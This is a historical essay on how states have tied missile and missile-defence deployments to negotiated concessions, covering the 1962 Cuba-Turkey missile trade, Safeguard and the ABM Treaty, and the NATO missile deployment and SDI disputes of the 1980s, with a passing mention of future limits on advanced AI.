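# Linking Weapons Deployments to Negotiated Concessions, from Missile Defence to Advanced AI

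## Why missile defences and deployments are bargained over

States sometimes offer to deploy, delay, limit or remove a missile or a missile defence in return for something from a rival, such as a matching limit or a promise not to attack. A deployment commitment is a promise to field, not to field, to limit or to remove a weapon at a stated place or time. Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. The United States and the Soviet Union bargained this way for much of the Cold War, and Russia and China took up the practice in later disputes. The same bargaining questions come up for any limit that Washington and Beijing might set on advanced artificial intelligence.

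### Cuba and Turkey, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. The United States had its own nuclear missiles close to Soviet territory, with 45 Jupiter intermediate-range ballistic missiles stationed in Italy and Turkey under agreements with both governments. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval "quarantine" on Cuba. On 26 October the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to him privately and offered to stop shipping arms to the island if the United States declared that it would not invade. A day later Khrushchev asked for more. In a broadcast message, which the JFK Library reproduces, he offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the Americans removed their "analogous means" from Turkey.

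President Kennedy's *Message to Chairman Khrushchev Calling for Removal of Soviet Missiles From Cuba* (1962) responded to Khrushchev's first offer without mentioning Turkey, where his second offer asked the United States to remove its own missiles. Kennedy asked for the missiles in Cuba to be removed under United Nations observation, and in return offered to lift the quarantine and give an assurance against invasion. He also warned against "linking these problems to the broader questions of European and world security".

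That same evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, made the link in private. According to Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey and needed four to five months, but could say nothing publicly because NATO had formally decided on the bases and an open trade would tear the alliance apart. Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) gives a different account, in which there could be "no quid pro quo". A later sentence in the typed text, crossed out by hand, mentions four or five months.

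On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba. *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), a private message sent the same day, set out the understanding about the missiles in Turkey, including the timetable. Robert Kennedy handed the letter back two days later. According to Dobrynin's (1962) report of the meeting, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, Kennedy confirmed the understanding, explained that such a letter might one day surface and ruin his political career, and offered his word as the only guarantee. In his own note on the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Kennedy again denied any deal and again wrote that Washington expected to settle the matter with its allies in four or five months.

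More evidence supports Dobrynin's version. The timetable is in both men's papers, the Jupiters were removed, and the president's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the trade. Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* counts nine American officials who knew at the time. Two of them, the secretaries of state and defence, denied the trade to Congress. President Kennedy denied it to former president Truman ("We rejected that"), according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. The Italian and Turkish governments were told that modern Polaris submarines would replace an obsolete missile, which was true but incomplete. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, still found in January 1963 that "almost everyone" he spoke to in Rome suspected an agreement with Moscow.

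The United States used aerial photographs and inspections at sea to check that the Soviet Union was removing its missiles from Cuba. Reconnaissance flights on 1 November showed bulldozed launch pads at the medium-range sites, but nobody in Washington knew where the missiles had gone. Fidel Castro's government refused to let inspectors onto the island, so Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet negotiator at the United Nations, proposed inspecting the missiles at sea instead. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* describes these inspections ship by ship. Moscow supplied a list of the vessels carrying missiles home, and American warships came alongside to look. The Soviet crews rolled back the canvas covers but left an inner weather seal in place, and the Pentagon told its captains not to ask for more. By 11 November the Americans had seen and photographed 42 missiles.

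That was the number Kuznetsov had declared. It was well below the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 30 October estimate of 48 medium-range and 24 to 32 intermediate-range missiles. The Americans could confirm that the Soviet Union had removed what it said it had, but a count at sea could not show that nothing remained on land, so they kept flying over Cuba without the consent of Moscow or Havana. A U.S. Navy photograph caption records that in December a Soviet crew also opened crates on deck so that American aircraft could inspect the IL-28 bombers inside.

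Removing the Jupiters from Turkey took longer because Washington had to bargain again, this time with Turkey. American papers published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the Turkish general staff agreed only after the United States reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised earlier delivery of fighter-bombers and agreed to send a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir. Dismantling began in Italy on 1 April 1963 and in Turkey on 15 April. On 25 April Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the president that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday". This was just under six months after the promise to remove the missiles within four or five months.

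The published plans include no Soviet inspection. American officials kept photographers away from the launch sites but set no special limits on pictures of missiles in transit, partly to avoid an air of mystery. This is a guess, but Moscow could have followed the removal through sightings of the trucks, the Turkish government's announcement in January and its own intelligence.

The private letters point to an exchange, although for 25 years the official American account was that Khrushchev had backed down in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba. Readers of that account could reasonably conclude that firmness had been enough. The historian Philip Nash calls the exchange the "first arms reduction agreement" of the Cold War, since both sides dismantled working nuclear missiles, though the agreement was verbal and secret.

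### Why a defence can look like a threat

The Jupiters were offensive weapons, so Moscow had a clear reason to want them removed. It is less obvious why a state would make concessions to stop its rival from building a defence.

Deterrence keeps two nuclear powers from attacking each other because each expects the other to retaliate. Only the weapons that survive a first strike can be used to retaliate, and they may be a small part of the original force. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* traces the classic argument to a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They wanted both superpowers to keep secure retaliatory forces, and they advised against combining weapons aimed at the other side's missiles with defences against the missiles that survived. Their aim was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

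Suppose side A has 150 interceptors and fires two at each incoming warhead, so it can engage 75 warheads. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of a kill, both will miss 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and the warhead will get through. A therefore stops 75%, or about 56, of the 75 warheads.

A missile defence that can stop 56 warheads is a good deal more useful to side A if A strikes first than if it waits to be attacked, whatever A intends. If side B attacks with 1,550 warheads, the limit that the New START treaty of 2010 placed on each side's deployed strategic warheads, the defence stops under 4% of them. Nearly 1,500 arrive, so the defence makes no practical difference. If A attacks first and leaves B with 200 warheads, the same defence stops 28% of B's retaliation, and 144 warheads arrive.

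B can respond by building more warheads. If only 200 in every 1,550 survive, it has to deploy roughly 435 extra warheads to replace the 56 it lost. A modest defence can contribute to an arms race in this way. The defence stops a larger share of a small arsenal. If B has only 50 survivors, A can fire three interceptors at each, which raises the chance of a kill to 87.5%, and about six warheads get through.

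These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The calculation treats the two interceptors fired at each warhead as independent, but a decoy that fools one will probably fool the other. In the worst case for A, the second shot adds nothing, and the defence stops about 37 of the 200 warheads, or 19%. B's planners cannot count on that. If they assume that every interceptor works and that A fires only one per warhead, they must expect to lose 150 of the 200. Reasonable estimates of how many warheads the same 150 interceptors would stop can therefore differ by a factor of four.

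A serious objection is that 144 nuclear warheads are plenty. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, some scholars hold that nuclear weapons rule out great-power war almost regardless of the details, and others doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds. Reagan administration officials rejected the argument for a different reason. In Gallagher's account, they thought the danger came from aggressive Soviet leaders, and they wanted the means to limit damage if deterrence failed. Someone who shares that view will see a missile defence as purely defensive.

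The objection about numbers is right about the first 150 interceptors, but B has most reason to fear the next few hundred. With 400 interceptors, A could fire twice at each of the 200 surviving warheads, and 50 would get through. If B wants a limit, it has reason to ask while the system is small and the threat is still mostly hypothetical, but that is also when A finds the complaint least convincing.

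### How a link makes a deal

B therefore wants a limit on A's defences, but A has little reason to grant one by itself. Linking the limit to a concession from B can give A a reason. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett (1979) showed in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* how two proposals that each fail alone can succeed as a package, and James Sebenius (1983) developed the point in *Negotiation Arithmetic*.

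Suppose A is ahead in missile defence and B is ahead in heavy missiles, which are large rockets that can carry many warheads. The numbers below show how much security each government believes it would gain or lose, in arbitrary units.

| Proposal | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit defences only | −4 | +6 |
| Limit heavy missiles only | +6 | −4 |
| Limit both | +2 | +2 |

A refuses the first proposal, B refuses the second, and both accept the third. In principle, B could instead pay A five units in cash to accept a limit on defences and still come out one unit ahead, but governments rarely sell military restraint for money. A concession on another weapon takes the place of the payment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a somewhat similar bargain. It capped battleships at a ratio unfavourable to Japan and also restricted fortified bases.

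Adding issues can also destroy a deal, as Sebenius stressed. If a third item leaves A 3 worse off and B 1 better off, A's total falls to −1 and A rejects the deal. Extra issues take time to negotiate as well, which was President Kennedy's stated reason for keeping European security out of the Cuban settlement, though he was about to include part of it secretly.

The table's weakness is that its entries are beliefs. Gallagher argues that judgements about missile defence, or about a rival's intentions, rest on political premises that evidence seldom settles. This can help in the short run. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes people who want disarmament, those who want stability and those who want an advantage for their own side, and finds that successful agreements have served several of these purposes at once. Over a longer period it causes trouble. If a new government in A puts its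 loss from limiting defences at 7 instead of 4, the package is worth −1 to A, even though neither side has built or broken anything.

### Four forms of linkage

Governments have tied weapons to concessions in at least four ways, and each tends to go wrong differently.

A bargaining chip is a system that a government funds or fields at least partly so that it can give it up in a negotiation. To win a concession, the system has to look worth keeping, and the people who build, command or host it may come to believe that it is. The Jupiter missiles show how hard it is to give up even a bad weapon, although they were not built as bargaining chips. Washington considered them obsolete and vulnerable, but General Lauris Norstad, NATO's departing commander in Europe, objected that removing them would weaken the alliance's nuclear capability, and Turkey's defence minister worried about his country's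 confidence in the United States.

A government can also threaten to deploy weapons on a set date, and offer to cancel or reduce the deployment if talks succeed in time. NATO did this in 1979 with new American missiles for Western Europe. The date puts pressure on the rival, but also on the government that set it, because if the date passes with neither a deal nor a deployment, its next such threat will be harder to believe.

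Sometimes a state demands that a third country refuse to host another state's weapon. China, for example, pressed South Korea over THAAD, an American missile defence battery. The host has its own reasons for wanting the weapon, which often have more to do with the protection its ally provides than with the state that objects to it, and it suffers much of the harm from the quarrel. It may also hold a veto that the larger powers have overlooked. Castro had no part in the bargain of 1962, but he refused to admit inspectors and so blocked the United Nations arrangements that President Kennedy had made a condition of his pledge not to invade Cuba.

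In the loosest form, one government declares that it will hold off for as long as its rival does. Such a pause on a deployment is a moratorium. According to Gallagher's summary, Schelling and Halperin recommended tacit reciprocal restraint of this kind alongside explicit agreements. Either side can begin or end such restraint alone, without a treaty or a vote in a legislature. If nobody wrote the condition down, the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has breached it.

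### Why promises are hard to believe

In all these forms, the two sides rarely carry out their halves of the bargain at the same time. A commitment problem exists when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and both know this. In the table above, suppose B scraps its heavy missiles first, which gives A its gain of 6. If A then goes ahead with its defences, it also avoids the loss of 4, and B has given up its missiles for nothing. B can foresee this, so it keeps its missiles, and both sides miss out on the 2 they could have gained.

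Khrushchev made almost the same complaint in a letter to Kennedy on 11 December 1962, which the State Department has published in excerpts. He wrote that his missiles and bombers had left Cuba ahead of time, but that fulfilment of the American promise never to invade "cannot be as clearly demonstrated" because the promise had no end date. He asked Kennedy to put the pledge into documents registered with the United Nations, and said he trusted that it would outlast Kennedy's presidency. Kennedy replied that the United States still needed assurance that the weapons would not return and that Cuba would commit no aggression.

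Kennedy and Khrushchev never signed their agreement that Soviet missiles would stay out of Cuba and the United States would not invade. A later memorandum to which these excerpts are attached describes the understanding as "an implicit one, which was never formally buttoned down", and notes that there was no evidence of Soviet missiles returning and that the United States had not invaded. The arrangement held even after Kennedy died in 1963 and Khrushchev lost power in 1964. One likely reason is that each side could have dropped its commitment if the other had broken its own.

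The no-invasion pledge and Robert Kennedy's word about Turkey were both political assurances, meaning stated intentions that are not legally binding and usually not subject to inspection. The assurance about Turkey was much easier to trust because a single physical act, removing the missiles, would fulfil it within a few months. The no-invasion pledge was open-ended, so no single act could fulfil it.

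A binding agreement can end through withdrawal or violation. Withdrawal means leaving the agreement by the procedure it provides, usually with some months' notice. Violation means doing what the agreement forbids while still belonging to it, normally in secret. A state that fears violation needs to be able to detect it. Detection is not much help against withdrawal, which the other side announces, so a state needs enough warning to adjust and something to fall back on. Political assurances have no exit procedure, which makes withdrawal and violation harder to tell apart. A government that abandons an assurance will say that it has changed its policy, and the other government will accuse it of breaking its word. If the assurance was oral, there may be two incompatible records of what was promised, as there are for the evening of 27 October.

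### How one side checks the other

Verification is how one side judges whether the other is keeping an agreement. The least intrusive tools are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means, which watch from outside. The flights over Cuba in 1962 served the same purpose but, unlike satellites, entered Cuban airspace. Dobrynin protested about this to Robert Kennedy, who answered that without the flights the Americans would still believe Soviet assurances that there were no long-range missiles on the island.

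A treaty verified by tools such as satellites exposes nothing new because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out, satellites photograph an adversary's bases whether or not the two states have an agreement. But a state can only verify limits on what it can see, so this method works best for deals about large objects such as ships and missiles. Checking anything smaller or indoors requires on-site inspection, by people or instruments, with the host's consent. Hosts have good reason to hesitate, because the access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to a rival. American and Soviet inspection teams, for example, routinely had an intelligence component.

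Schelling, Halperin and their colleagues rejected the earlier American demand for proven, intrusive inspection before any limit could begin. In Gallagher's summary, national technical means were "adequate" if they could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm. The interceptor example illustrates this standard. If A secretly adds 10 interceptors to its 150, it stops about four more warheads, and B can tolerate missing that. If A secretly adds 150 instead, it stops about 112 of B's 200 surviving warheads, or 56%. The smallest build-up that B's sensors must detect lies somewhere between these two, and they must detect it early enough for B to respond.

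The same group also expected arguments about compliance, and treated them as continued negotiation over what the rule meant, why someone was not following it, and how to put it right. Something similar happened in the Atlantic on 8 November 1962, when the destroyer *Perry* asked the Soviet freighter *Volgoles* to uncover its missiles and the crew refused. The Navy passed the details to the American negotiators in New York so that they could protest to Kuznetsov that afternoon. The next morning another destroyer asked again, and the crew pulled back the canvas. The Soviet delegation then complained that the Americans had stopped the *Volgoles* twice, and the Navy replied that the crew's refusal had made the second stop necessary.

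## Safeguard and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1969 to 1976

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against ballistic missiles, and agreed to a five-year freeze on some offensive weapons. President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, argued that they could get limits on Soviet missiles only because the United States had a missile defence, Safeguard, to bargain with. Congress had come close to refusing to fund Safeguard.

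### A tied vote in the Senate

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird proposed Safeguard in March 1969 as a system of a dozen sites with nuclear-armed interceptors. The first sites would protect silos of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Later sites would give cities some protection against an accidental launch or the small missile force that American officials expected China to build. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, also believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a defence far better than anything the Soviet Union could field.

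Opponents doubted that such a complicated system would work, and feared that both sides would build more missiles to get through it. Some wanted to continue the research but drop the deployment. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine, argued for this in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, warning that the country would regret the cost of deploying too early. Time reported that $759.1 million was at stake, out of a military bill of more than $20 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment by only 10 votes to 7. The University of Toronto's *30 June 1969* recounts that the Canadian ambassador reported this vote to Ottawa and guessed that the full Senate might divide 51 to 49.

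He was nearly right. On 6 August the Senate split 50-50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, that opposed Safeguard but left research on other defences alone. Histories often credit Vice President Spiro Agnew's tie-breaking vote with saving the programme, although the amendment would have failed on a tie without it. The same day the Senate rejected, by 49 to 51, an amendment by Philip Hart that would have allowed research but barred deployment. (The roll calls are in Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* and *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.)

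Congress generally accepted the argument that Safeguard would be useful in the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001). But Nixon and Kissinger may not have planned from the start to trade Safeguard away. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike.

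Officials also disagreed about whether building more of Safeguard would help the talks. In January 1970 the State Department thought another step would "somewhat" strengthen the American position. Gerard Smith, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, preferred to continue with the first phase and put off the next, so that Washington could still agree to ban missile defences or limit them to one around each capital. In *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard* (1970), Kissinger told Nixon of signs that Bell Telephone Laboratories, the main contractor, considered the system inadequate as designed.

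In April 1970 the American delegation offered, as one option, to limit each side to a defence of its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation showed interest. Laird and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an aide to Kissinger, then worried that the news would leak, because Congress would see little reason to fund larger defences if it knew Moscow would settle for minimal ones. Any government that needs a legislature to fund its bargaining chip faces this problem, because each sign that the rival is willing to trade weakens the case for funding it.

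The Senate preserved the funding for the moment on 12 August 1970, when it voted 52 to 47 against an amendment to remove $322.2 million for additional sites (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*).

### Vietnam, the Middle East and Berlin

Nixon had meanwhile sought political concessions in return for holding the talks at all. In a letter to Laird and the secretary of state, William Rogers, on 4 February 1969, he wrote that conflict in one place and real cooperation in another could not continue side by side for long. He therefore wanted the timing of arms talks to depend partly on progress in the Middle East and in the Paris negotiations over Vietnam, and he wanted Washington to keep open the option of having no talks. The letter appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. On 6 February, Kissinger explained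 to reporters that political disputes had caused most of the recent dangers of war, and that arms control by itself might merely make those disputes safer to pursue.

Nixon was less firm with other audiences. He told congressional leaders later that month that progress on one front was not "a condition" of progress on the other, and he said much the same to the French president, Charles de Gaulle. He believed that the Soviet Union had influence over North Vietnam because it supplied 85% of the country's weapons, but he acknowledged that the Soviet rivalry with China made the matter delicate.

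The SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, with both conflicts unsettled. Burr concludes that linkage "fell short". One likely reason is that the United States wanted the talks too, and many Americans were pressing for them, so refusing to attend would have hurt Nixon as well as Moscow. Another is that the demand was vague, so Moscow could not tell how much help in Vietnam would be enough, especially when the president denied setting a condition.

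In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger had held back arms talks to get Soviet help elsewhere, including over Vietnam. By 1971 they had reversed the linkage and were holding back agreements elsewhere to get an arms deal. Moscow wanted a settlement on the status of Berlin, which the four occupying powers were negotiating. *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan's study based on Nixon's secret White House recordings, reports that Kissinger was prepared to stall, even if the delay brought down the West German government. Kissinger also hoped to use Washington's tentative opening to China, telling the president that "we can whipsaw the two of them". This pressure was easier to apply than the attempt over Vietnam, because American diplomats could themselves slow down the Berlin talks.

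### Tying defences to offensive missiles

The lasting link was between limits on defences and limits on offensive missiles. The United States had stopped adding missiles but was starting to put several separately aimed warheads on each one. The Soviet Union was building quickly, including very large missiles that American officials thought could one day destroy Minuteman silos. Nixon and Kissinger therefore refused to limit defences unless Moscow also limited its offensive build-up.

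Moscow preferred to limit only defences, which would have left its missile programme untouched, and in December 1970 it formally proposed settling defences first. Some American officials also liked the idea because they expected strict limits on defences to be enough to slow the build-up of missiles.

Kissinger bypassed both the Soviet delegation and his own. On 9 January 1971 he met Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador who had reported Robert Kennedy's promise about the Turkish missiles in 1962. Kissinger offered an agreement on defences if Moscow froze construction of new land-based intercontinental missiles while the two sides worked on a wider limit. In February Dobrynin reported that the Politburo accepted the link in principle, though it still preferred a deal on defences only. After a delay caused by a Communist Party congress, Moscow accepted the basic terms in late April.

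Kissinger and Dobrynin argued for another month about timing. Kissinger wanted the Soviet premier's letter to state that the sides would conclude both agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin replied that this was already implied, and that asking the Politburo to change the letter would cause ill will. Nixon was unhappy but settled for American memoranda recording his government's understanding. Rogers, Laird and Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, learned of the private talks only on 19 May.

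Nixon announced the deal on television the next day. The two governments would concentrate that year on limiting missile defences, and together with that agreement would accept "certain measures with respect to the limitation of offensive strategic weapons". The two sides soon disagreed over what "together" meant. Soviet negotiators in Vienna said they would discuss the freeze on offensive weapons only after negotiations on the defence agreement were finished, though both could be concluded at the same time. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin and told the American ambassador handling the Berlin talks to drag them out.

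Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, kept the limits on defensive and offensive weapons linked by signing both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. However, the treaty on defences had no end date, while the offensive freeze was an interim agreement lasting five years. Laird had pointed out this weakness a year earlier.

### The treaty's terms

The ABM Treaty prohibited either country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Article III allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site each. Neither side gave up much, because Congress had refused to fund a site around Washington and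 the Soviet Union had no interest in building one to protect its missiles.

Under Article XII, each side would verify the other's compliance using its own national technical means, and neither would interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. The treaty also created a joint commission for questions about compliance, but it did not provide for inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman explain this by comparing the 1972 agreements with a freeze that the United States had proposed in 1964. The 1964 proposal failed because it required inspections inside the other side's territory. By the early 1970s, American satellites could reliably see missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

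Missile defences were suitable for checking because they needed large radars and fixed launch sites, but tests were harder to check. The treaty allowed some defences, so each side could go on testing them at agreed ranges, and the other had to judge whether a radar or an anti-aircraft missile was really part of a defence against long-range missiles. Under a complete ban, any test of a missile defence would have been evidence of cheating. The negotiators wrote technical definitions to help each side make these judgements, including limits on radar power. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that American tests could continue.

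Article XV of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Defense Department and Kissinger's staff insisted on this clause, although the Soviet negotiators and the American officials who saw missile defence as inherently destabilising considered it unnecessary. Nixon later wrote that he had meant the treaty to be temporary, so the clause probably mattered more to him than the words "unlimited duration" in the same article. The United States used the clause to leave the treaty in 2002.

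### Did the chip buy the treaty?

It is easier to answer this by taking the ABM limits and the offensive freeze separately.

The Soviet Union seems to have needed little persuading to limit missile defences. It had agreed to hold talks in 1968, before Nixon took office and before Safeguard existed (though Safeguard's predecessor, Sentinel, was already planned). In 1970 it accepted in principle the low levels that Washington proposed. It also had doubts about its own system. In August 1970 Central Intelligence Agency analysts noted that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans to defend Moscow, probably, they thought, because a determined attacker could overwhelm or exhaust the interceptors. Neither superpower wanted to pay for a race in missile defences. Nixon told de Gaulle that both would like to reduce the financial burden, although he said that cost would not decide his own policy.

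The freeze is better evidence that Safeguard mattered. Soviet delegates raised concerns about the system in the first round of talks. Moscow then spent months trying to limit defences without limiting its missiles, and agreed to freeze them when Kissinger refused. It would have had no reason to agree if it had not cared about American defences. Safeguard had survived Senate votes in 1969 and 1970, so Moscow could not safely assume that Congress would cancel it.

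*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a set of talking points from May 1972 attributed to Kissinger's office, makes the bargain look attractive for Washington. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and could not deploy a new submarine before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, but the agreement limited it to 62. In return, Washington gave up missile defence sites that it had little prospect of building.

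But the same notes give reason to doubt that Safeguard was worth much as a bargaining chip. According to them, the administration could not have got the full system through Congress "under any circumstances", and a four-site version had support mostly as a bargaining chip. They add that the Soviet Union may not have planned to add land-based missiles anyway. The freeze also let both sides put more warheads on each missile. The American programme alone would roughly double the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles, from about 1,100 to 2,100.

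If Congress would have stopped Safeguard anyway, it is odd that Moscow made any concessions to limit it. The most plausible explanation is that Moscow wanted to limit whatever the United States might build later. A treaty would bind a future Congress that was keener on missile defence and restrain a country with more advanced electronics. Moscow also had other reasons to want a deal in 1971, including Berlin, a summit meeting and fear of an American alignment with China. American documents don't show how much each motive mattered, and evidence from the Soviet side is limited.

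If one more senator had opposed Safeguard in August 1969 and the House had not restored the money, the American delegation would have had only a research programme to offer. Moscow would probably still have accepted tight limits on missile defences, since they suited it, but it is harder to see why it would have capped its submarines. This rough test suggests that Safeguard probably helped to secure the freeze but was probably not needed for the limits on defences.

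### The chip's defenders

A common objection to bargaining chips is that governments do not give them up, because the programme's supporters resist the trade. The history of Safeguard partly supports this objection.

Laird and Packard supported strict limits in late 1969, when they thought Congress would pay for only two sites and wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same level. In the summer of 1970 they thought Congress might fund four if the sites protected missile fields. The Defense Department then began demanding a four-to-one American advantage, although Moscow had already accepted equal limits. The two delegations spent most of a year negotiating the ratio, and the Americans retreated to two-to-one. Kissinger privately admitted he had "no military rationale" for the sites protecting missiles. By late 1971 Laird and Packard had moved on to a different design, with short-range interceptors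 beside every silo, which would have meant thousands of interceptors for the United States and a single site for the Soviet Union.

Nixon and Kissinger overruled them because they had concluded that Moscow would accept nothing but equality. The United States therefore gave up most of Safeguard, but the programme's supporters kept one site to gain experience, permission to continue testing, and the right to withdraw from the treaty. Congress had funded Safeguard partly as a bargaining chip, and after the trade the administration sought money for other weapons on similar grounds. In the 1972 briefing notes, it asked Congress to fund a new missile submarine and a new bomber to strengthen the American position in the next round of talks. The United States went on to build the submarine, under the name Trident.

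The remaining Safeguard site, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House voted to close it the next day. Its 100 interceptors offered little defence against a Soviet force of more than 1,500 land-based missiles, some of which now carried several warheads. The Army shut the site down in February 1976 but kept its long-range radar running for early warning. The Soviet Union kept its missile defence around Moscow.

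The closure fits the view that Congress would have stopped Safeguard without any treaty. But it doesn't settle the question, because the treaty had made the site much less useful by forbidding the other sites planned alongside it. The United States had not asked the Soviet Union for anything in return for the closure, and received nothing.

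## Missiles in Europe and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1979 to 1991

The 1972 freeze on offensive missiles covered those that could fly from one superpower to the other, but not intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory. In the later 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. West European governments feared that an American president might hesitate to answer an attack on Europe with missiles fired from the United States, because the Soviet Union would then strike American cities.

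### A deployment with a date

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to put 572 single-warhead American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983. They chose 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, which would replace an older Pershing model, and 464 slower, ground-launched cruise missiles. The ministers also proposed talks with Moscow, whose purpose, according to NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), was "to obviate the need for such deployments". The headings of the communiqué, NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979), also list the withdrawal of 1,000 American nuclear warheads.

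The new missiles had two purposes that partly conflicted. One was to give NATO something to trade for the SS-20s. The other was to tie the United States more closely to the defence of Europe by making it more likely that a war there would involve American nuclear weapons. Someone who cared mainly about the second purpose would want some American missiles in Europe even if the Soviet Union removed every SS-20.

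The Soviet government at first refused to talk. Leonid Zamyatin, a Soviet spokesman, said that NATO's leaders had "destroyed the basis for negotiations" by deciding to deploy the missiles, according to *Soviets reaffirm stand* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. The Soviet government later agreed to negotiate, and formal talks opened in Geneva in November 1981.

Earlier that month President Ronald Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. It would have had to destroy weapons it already had, while NATO gave up weapons it might never manage to deploy, given the large protests in the host countries. The proposal also left out the British and French nuclear forces, which Moscow wanted to count.

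In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of their own during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher would carry four cruise missiles, for a total of 300 warheads, and each Soviet launcher would carry an SS-20 with three warheads, for a total of 225. The United States would give up the Pershing II, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia. Both governments rejected the compromise. Washington disliked giving up its fast missile while Moscow kept one, and Moscow still did not accept any new American missiles in Europe.

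NATO went ahead with the deployment on schedule. The West German parliament approved it on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Carrying out the threat protected NATO's credibility but halted negotiations over the SS-20s for more than a year.

### A defence that Reagan would not trade

By then the two governments were also in dispute over missile defence. On 23 March 1983 Reagan had announced a research programme on defences against Soviet ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Researchers would study lasers and other weapons, some based in space, that might destroy missiles in flight. The ABM Treaty banned space-based defences, so the United States could not deploy them without changing or leaving the treaty.

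Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to weaken their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Pavel Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences, which they expected Moscow to value mainly as protection against a weakened American retaliation. The Pershing II added to Soviet fears because it could hit targets on Soviet territory with very little warning.

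Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear missiles, and he saw SDI as insurance in case someone rebuilt them afterwards. He compared it to keeping a gas mask, so often that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained that he had heard about gas masks "probably ten times already". Reagan also offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev dismissed the offer, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) suggest that if Gorbachev had accepted, the American military would have fought Reagan over it, while public opinion would have supported him. But Gorbachev would have had to rely on a later president to keep Reagan's promise, against the wishes of much of the American government.

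In November 1984 the two sides agreed to resume talks. Podvig doubts that SDI brought the Soviet Union back, as some people have claimed. Moscow insisted on discussing space weapons, but it already believed that neither side could safely cut offensive missiles without limits on defences. Washington agreed to include them, and the new talks covered space, strategic missiles and intermediate-range missiles in parallel. Soviet officials even considered signing an agreement on offensive missiles first and delaying its implementation until the space talks had finished.

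According to Yuri Nazarkin (2021), who negotiated on strategic arms for Moscow, the Soviet Union then offered to reduce its strategic forces if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. The treaty allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice, and the promise would have suspended that right for as long as the cuts would take.

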